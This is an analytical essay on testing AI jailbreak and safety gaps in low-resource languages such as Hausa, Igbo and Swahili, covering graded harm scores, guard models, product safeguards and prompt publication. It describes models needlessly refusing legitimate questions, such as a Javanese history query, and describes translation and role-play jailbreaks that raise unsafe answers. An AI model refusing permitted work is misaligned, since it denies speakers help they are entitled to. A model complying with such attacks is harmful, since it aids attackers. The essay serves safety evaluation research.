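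One solution is to grade how much harmful content an answer contains. *ROK-FORTRESS* attaches about six yes-or-no questions to each prompt. Each question has a weight from 1, for general information, to 3, for details that could directly enable serious harm. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer scores

score = total weight of the "yes" questions / total weight of all the questions

With weights of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, an answer that contains only the three general items scores 30%, and an answer that contains all six items scores 100%. An ordinary ASR could count each of these answers as one success.

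Across 14 models, Korean prompts scored 10.2 points lower than English ones. The Korean answers were also about half as long, so they may have contained less detail. But Korean needs fewer characters than English to say the same thing, so if the researchers measured length in characters, the shorter answers are weak evidence of less detail.

These scores came from model judges, which may miss a wrong detail in a fluent answer. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that graders of chemical, biological or cyber tests have both native fluency and expertise in the field, but few people have both for a low-resource language.

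The attacker also has to translate the answer back. If a set of instructions has ten essential details, and each has a 95% chance of being translated correctly, all ten will be correct only about 60% of the time. An expert might notice an error but also has less need of the model. Rough translation is less of a problem for propaganda, since the attacker can edit the text.

Even a correct answer may tell an attacker nothing they couldn't find elsewhere. The English web pages in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* already gave direct help with each harmful request, so an attacker who reads English could have opened them instead. Someone who reads only Igbo would gain more from the model's answer.

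The Frontier Model Forum wants tests of the most dangerous subjects to measure uplift, which is how much more a user can do with the model than without it. It suggests comparing the model with web searches in the target language. That comparison is right for a person who reads only that language, but an attacker who uses translation can also search in English, so their comparison should include the English web.

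The attacker may also have an easier method than translation. In the 2023 MultiJail experiments, a role-play instruction from a public website already worked on most of the English prompts, and also translating the prompts raised ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses by only about nine percentage points. Translation is still attractive to a casual attacker because it takes no skill and almost no money.

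A measure of cost would make these routes easier to compare. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. If an attacker could get the same help for less money from the weakest of the four, a translation weakness in the strongest would hardly change the overall risk.

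### What ordinary speakers face

For ordinary speakers, the first unknown is how often they make harmful requests. In an invented example, Hausa speakers send a chatbot a million messages a day, one message in 10,000 asks for something harmful, and the ASR is 20%, so the chatbot gives 20 harmful answers a day. If one message in 1,000 asks for something harmful, it gives 200. An error in the frequency therefore matters as much as an error in the ASR. Only the companies that hold the usage records can count the harmful requests in each language.

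Needless refusals could be far more common. If 2% of the same messages raise sensitive but legitimate subjects, and the model refuses 5% of those, it refuses 1,000 legitimate messages a day. Benign counterparts like those in MSafeTemp can help estimate the refusal rate, but not how often people ask such questions or how much a refusal harms them.

Lucas and colleagues describe a Javanese-speaking student who asks about the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia and gets a refusal, while an English speaker gets an informative answer. They also report that models follow instructions about 80% of the time in low-resource languages and nearly always in English. Speakers of these languages can therefore miss out on useful help even when the model does not refuse. They add that at least 22 countries require automated content moderation, and that governments could use it for censorship.

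A few harmful answers can still outweigh many needless refusals if the harm is severe. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment commissioned by Facebook, which found that before 2018 the company had not done enough to keep people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's systems failed to deal with posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. People wrote those posts without a chatbot, so neither case shows what a language model would add, but both show that a safety failure in a local language can harm people who aren't using the system.

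The tests leave out some severe harms. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 20 datasets for their Hausa, Swahili and French content and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. A low attack success rate on these datasets therefore doesn't measure how a model treats a suicidal person who writes in Hausa. A bare refusal could also endanger that person, so a test needs to check whether the answer offers suitable help.

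### What a test of the bare model misses

Most of the studies send prompts directly to a model, but people usually use a model through a product. The company that runs the product may screen prompts and answers with a guard model, add its own instructions before each conversation and suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests. A tester with permission can send thousands of prompts without being suspended, while an attacker might lose the account after a few dozen.

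If the guard checks the model's answers, the rate of harmful answers that reach the user is

product rate = model's ASR × share of harmful answers the guard misses

Suppose a model has an ASR of 5% in English and 20% in Igbo, and its guard misses 10% of harmful answers in English and 40% in Igbo. With the guard in place, the product's ASR is 0.5% in English and 8% in Igbo. The guard halves the gap from 15 points to 7.5, but attacks in Igbo now succeed 16 times as often as in English, up from four times. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the product separately so that developers can tell which part failed.

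Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how jailbreak risk can depend on the product. The two are the same model, but Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's tests, the safety instructions on its chat site, claude.ai, improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single prompts and conversations. A test through a programming interface without those instructions would overstate the risk on the site.

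Product features can also raise the risk. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested four commercial models that could fetch web pages. They did so for 39% of harmful requests in English and 73% in Igbo, while the rate for harmless requests was near 95% in both languages. For Claude Sonnet 4, the reported rates imply that about 11% of harmful requests in English and 61% in Igbo led to a fetch and then a harmful answer.

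Translating the developer's instructions and the tool's description from English into the test language also increased, by 6 to 12 percentage points, the share of harmful requests for which the four models fetched pages. A company that localises its product could therefore weaken the safeguards without changing the model.

Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the guard and the monitoring, so a test of the bare model is close to their real situation.

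### How well guard models cover low-resource languages

Guard models now claim to cover many languages. Sabadin and colleagues list 17 for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard, both of which rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. *HaloGuard 1.0* covers 46, including Swahili, isiZulu, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Somali. Its developers kept up to 70% of the data in the lowest-resource languages for testing, compared with 10% in high-resource ones. This leaves more test data for the languages where the guard has the least training data. But the test prompts come from the same translation process as the training prompts, so a high score would not show that the guard understands what speakers write.

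A moderation system's list of supported languages is also no evidence that it is accurate in them. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems, including two recent guard models, in 11 languages. They used pairs of hateful and harmless messages with similar wording, such as a slur used as an attack and the same word used with pride. They measured how often each system ranked the hateful message above the harmless one and compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of the 55 system-language combinations. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

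These were tests of hate speech, and a guard that misclassifies slurs might still detect a request for a weapon. But nearly all the models in UbuntuGuard did worse in African languages, and small agent guards changed their verdicts most in Swahili and Amharic.

To judge a guard, testers need to know both how much harm it misses and how often it raises false alarms. A guard that can't process Hausa and flags nothing has no false alarms, so it appears to treat Hausa speakers fairly if the report leaves out the harm it missed. *BabelSafe* reports both kinds of error for 11 multilingual guards, using MultiJail and its own test set.

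### Old models in new papers

Several papers from 2026 tested models that were already old. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, from October, tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. Gaikwad used the same Llama model in September, and Marx and Dunaiski tested Claude 3.5 Haiku. Research takes time, and old open-weight models are cheap to run and easy to retest. But a Nigerian regulator can't tell from these results whether a chatbot launched this autumn is safe in Yoruba.

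The age of the evidence is sometimes hard to see. Lucas and colleagues open by claiming that GPT-5 produces ethnic slurs in Javanese, but they cite a 2024 study, which predates GPT-5. Later in the paper, they cite the same study for similar behaviour in GPT-4.

Newer models have different results from older ones on at least one benchmark, MultiJail. *ROK-FORTRESS* includes a repeat of it with 13 models. The table shows the unsafe rate in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese minus the rate in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

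| Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

The overall rates were 24.5% in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones. Most of that difference comes from Llama 3.1, EXAONE 3.5 and Gemma 2. These three models date from 2024, although the paper describes all 13 models as released in 2025 or 2026. The average gap for the other ten is 0.6 points.

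The paper's summary of these results is less reliable than its figures. According to the summary, the gap is within one point for every leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google model, but Gemini 3 Pro's gap is 2.8 points. The summary also describes the overall difference as not statistically significant (p = 0.24). With 81,900 answers, an ordinary chi-square test on the individual answers would give a p-value far below 0.001, so the researchers must have tested something else, perhaps averages.

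Models may still be easier to jailbreak in low-resource languages even if the gap on MultiJail is near zero. The prompts have been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on them or on similar ones. The benchmark also covers only three low-resource languages, and the experiment with web pages found large increases in Igbo for commercial models such as GPT-4.1. The repeat does show that a gap measured on Llama 3.1 8B is a poor predictor of the gap on GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

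### What developers and governments test

The multilingual results that developers publish when they release a model often measure ability rather than safety. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 included its first comparison of accuracy in English and several low-resource languages. The multilingual section of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 covers two knowledge tests, GMMLU and MILU. A model that answers exam questions correctly in Yoruba could still comply with harmful requests in Yoruba.

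Anthropic also compared how Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, responded to harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and found only minimal differences. None of the seven is a low-resource language by the Common Crawl measure. Some outside tests cover more languages. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), for example, used 18.

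A test that covers many languages may be less thorough than it sounds. Onuoha and colleagues found that developers cite datasets covering a dozen or more languages as evidence of safety, although the part for one language may be small, machine-translated or checked by a single person. They recommend judging each language's part of a dataset separately. One project used the same process for Hausa and Swahili. The Swahili translations comfortably passed its quality threshold, but the Hausa ones fell below it.

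Vij and colleagues report on a joint government test with more human checking, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute with counterparts from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Most came from existing English benchmarks, and 48 came from a Japanese one. The institutes translated them by hand or by machine and had native speakers check the results. A model labelled each answer, and people then reviewed the labels.

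An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, so subtracting the acceptable share from 100% does not give an ASR. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, by at most about 10 to 15%. The models did worst on jailbreak prompts, with only about half of the answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one model. On privacy prompts, however, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages.

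Human review was essential because the model judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, which is as large as the differences between languages. The disagreements most often came from answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. The amount of text available in a language did not predict the judge's errors, since Swahili was among the four languages with less than about 5% disagreement and French had 8.3%.

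Some of the differences between languages may come from the reviewers, because each institute reviewed its own languages. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches with English to real differences in the answers, so differences in judgement could account for up to a fifth. The Cantonese prompts used Hong Kong references, but reviewers judged the answers by the laws and customs facing Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some of the requests were not harmful. Most languages also had few reviewers and only one run.

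The exercise is more useful as a model for later tests than as a guide to current risk, since Gemma 2 dates from 2024.

No developer or government can test every language in depth. The Frontier Model Forum suggests full testing for a few priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum standard for the rest. It recommends covering a wider range of languages in jailbreak tests because an attacker can use any language the model understands, however few people speak it.

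### Publishing or restricting the prompts

Publishing test prompts lets other people find mistakes in them. Because MultiJail was public, Zhang and colleagues could check its translations, and *ROK-FORTRESS* could repeat the test on newer models. The joint exercise's prompts are also public. When testers restrict access, researchers who speak the language may be unable to correct the translations, and small developers may be unable to use the prompts to fix their models. Onuoha and colleagues found that restrictions were more common for lower-resource languages, which have the fewest alternatives.

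The case for restricting access to test material depends on its content. A one-line request from MultiJail gives an attacker almost no help, since anyone could write it. A jailbreak shown to work on current models is more useful, and a harmful answer can be dangerous by itself. For chemical, biological and advanced cyber tests, the Frontier Model Forum notes that even the questions may contain sensitive details, and that each added language exposes them to more translators, translation services and annotation platforms. Export laws may also limit who can read the questions.

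Published prompts can also end up in training data. A model may then learn to refuse those prompts without becoming safer in general, and its ASR will look too low. Restricting access to a translated set only partly solves the problem if the English seeds are already public, because a model that has learned to refuse an English prompt may also refuse a translation it has never seen. This is another reason to have native speakers write new prompts.

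Testers could publish ordinary hate-speech prompts and their benign counterparts, along with the translation method, the number of reviewers and the results for each language. They could share working jailbreaks and harmful answers only with researchers who apply for access, and keep prompts about mass-casualty weapons private.

Test developers could check whether their prompts have leaked into training data by asking the same native speakers to write twice as many prompts as the test needs. They would publish a random half and keep the rest private. If a later model refuses the published prompts much more often than the private ones, it was probably trained on the published ones, and the private prompts give a better estimate of its safety.
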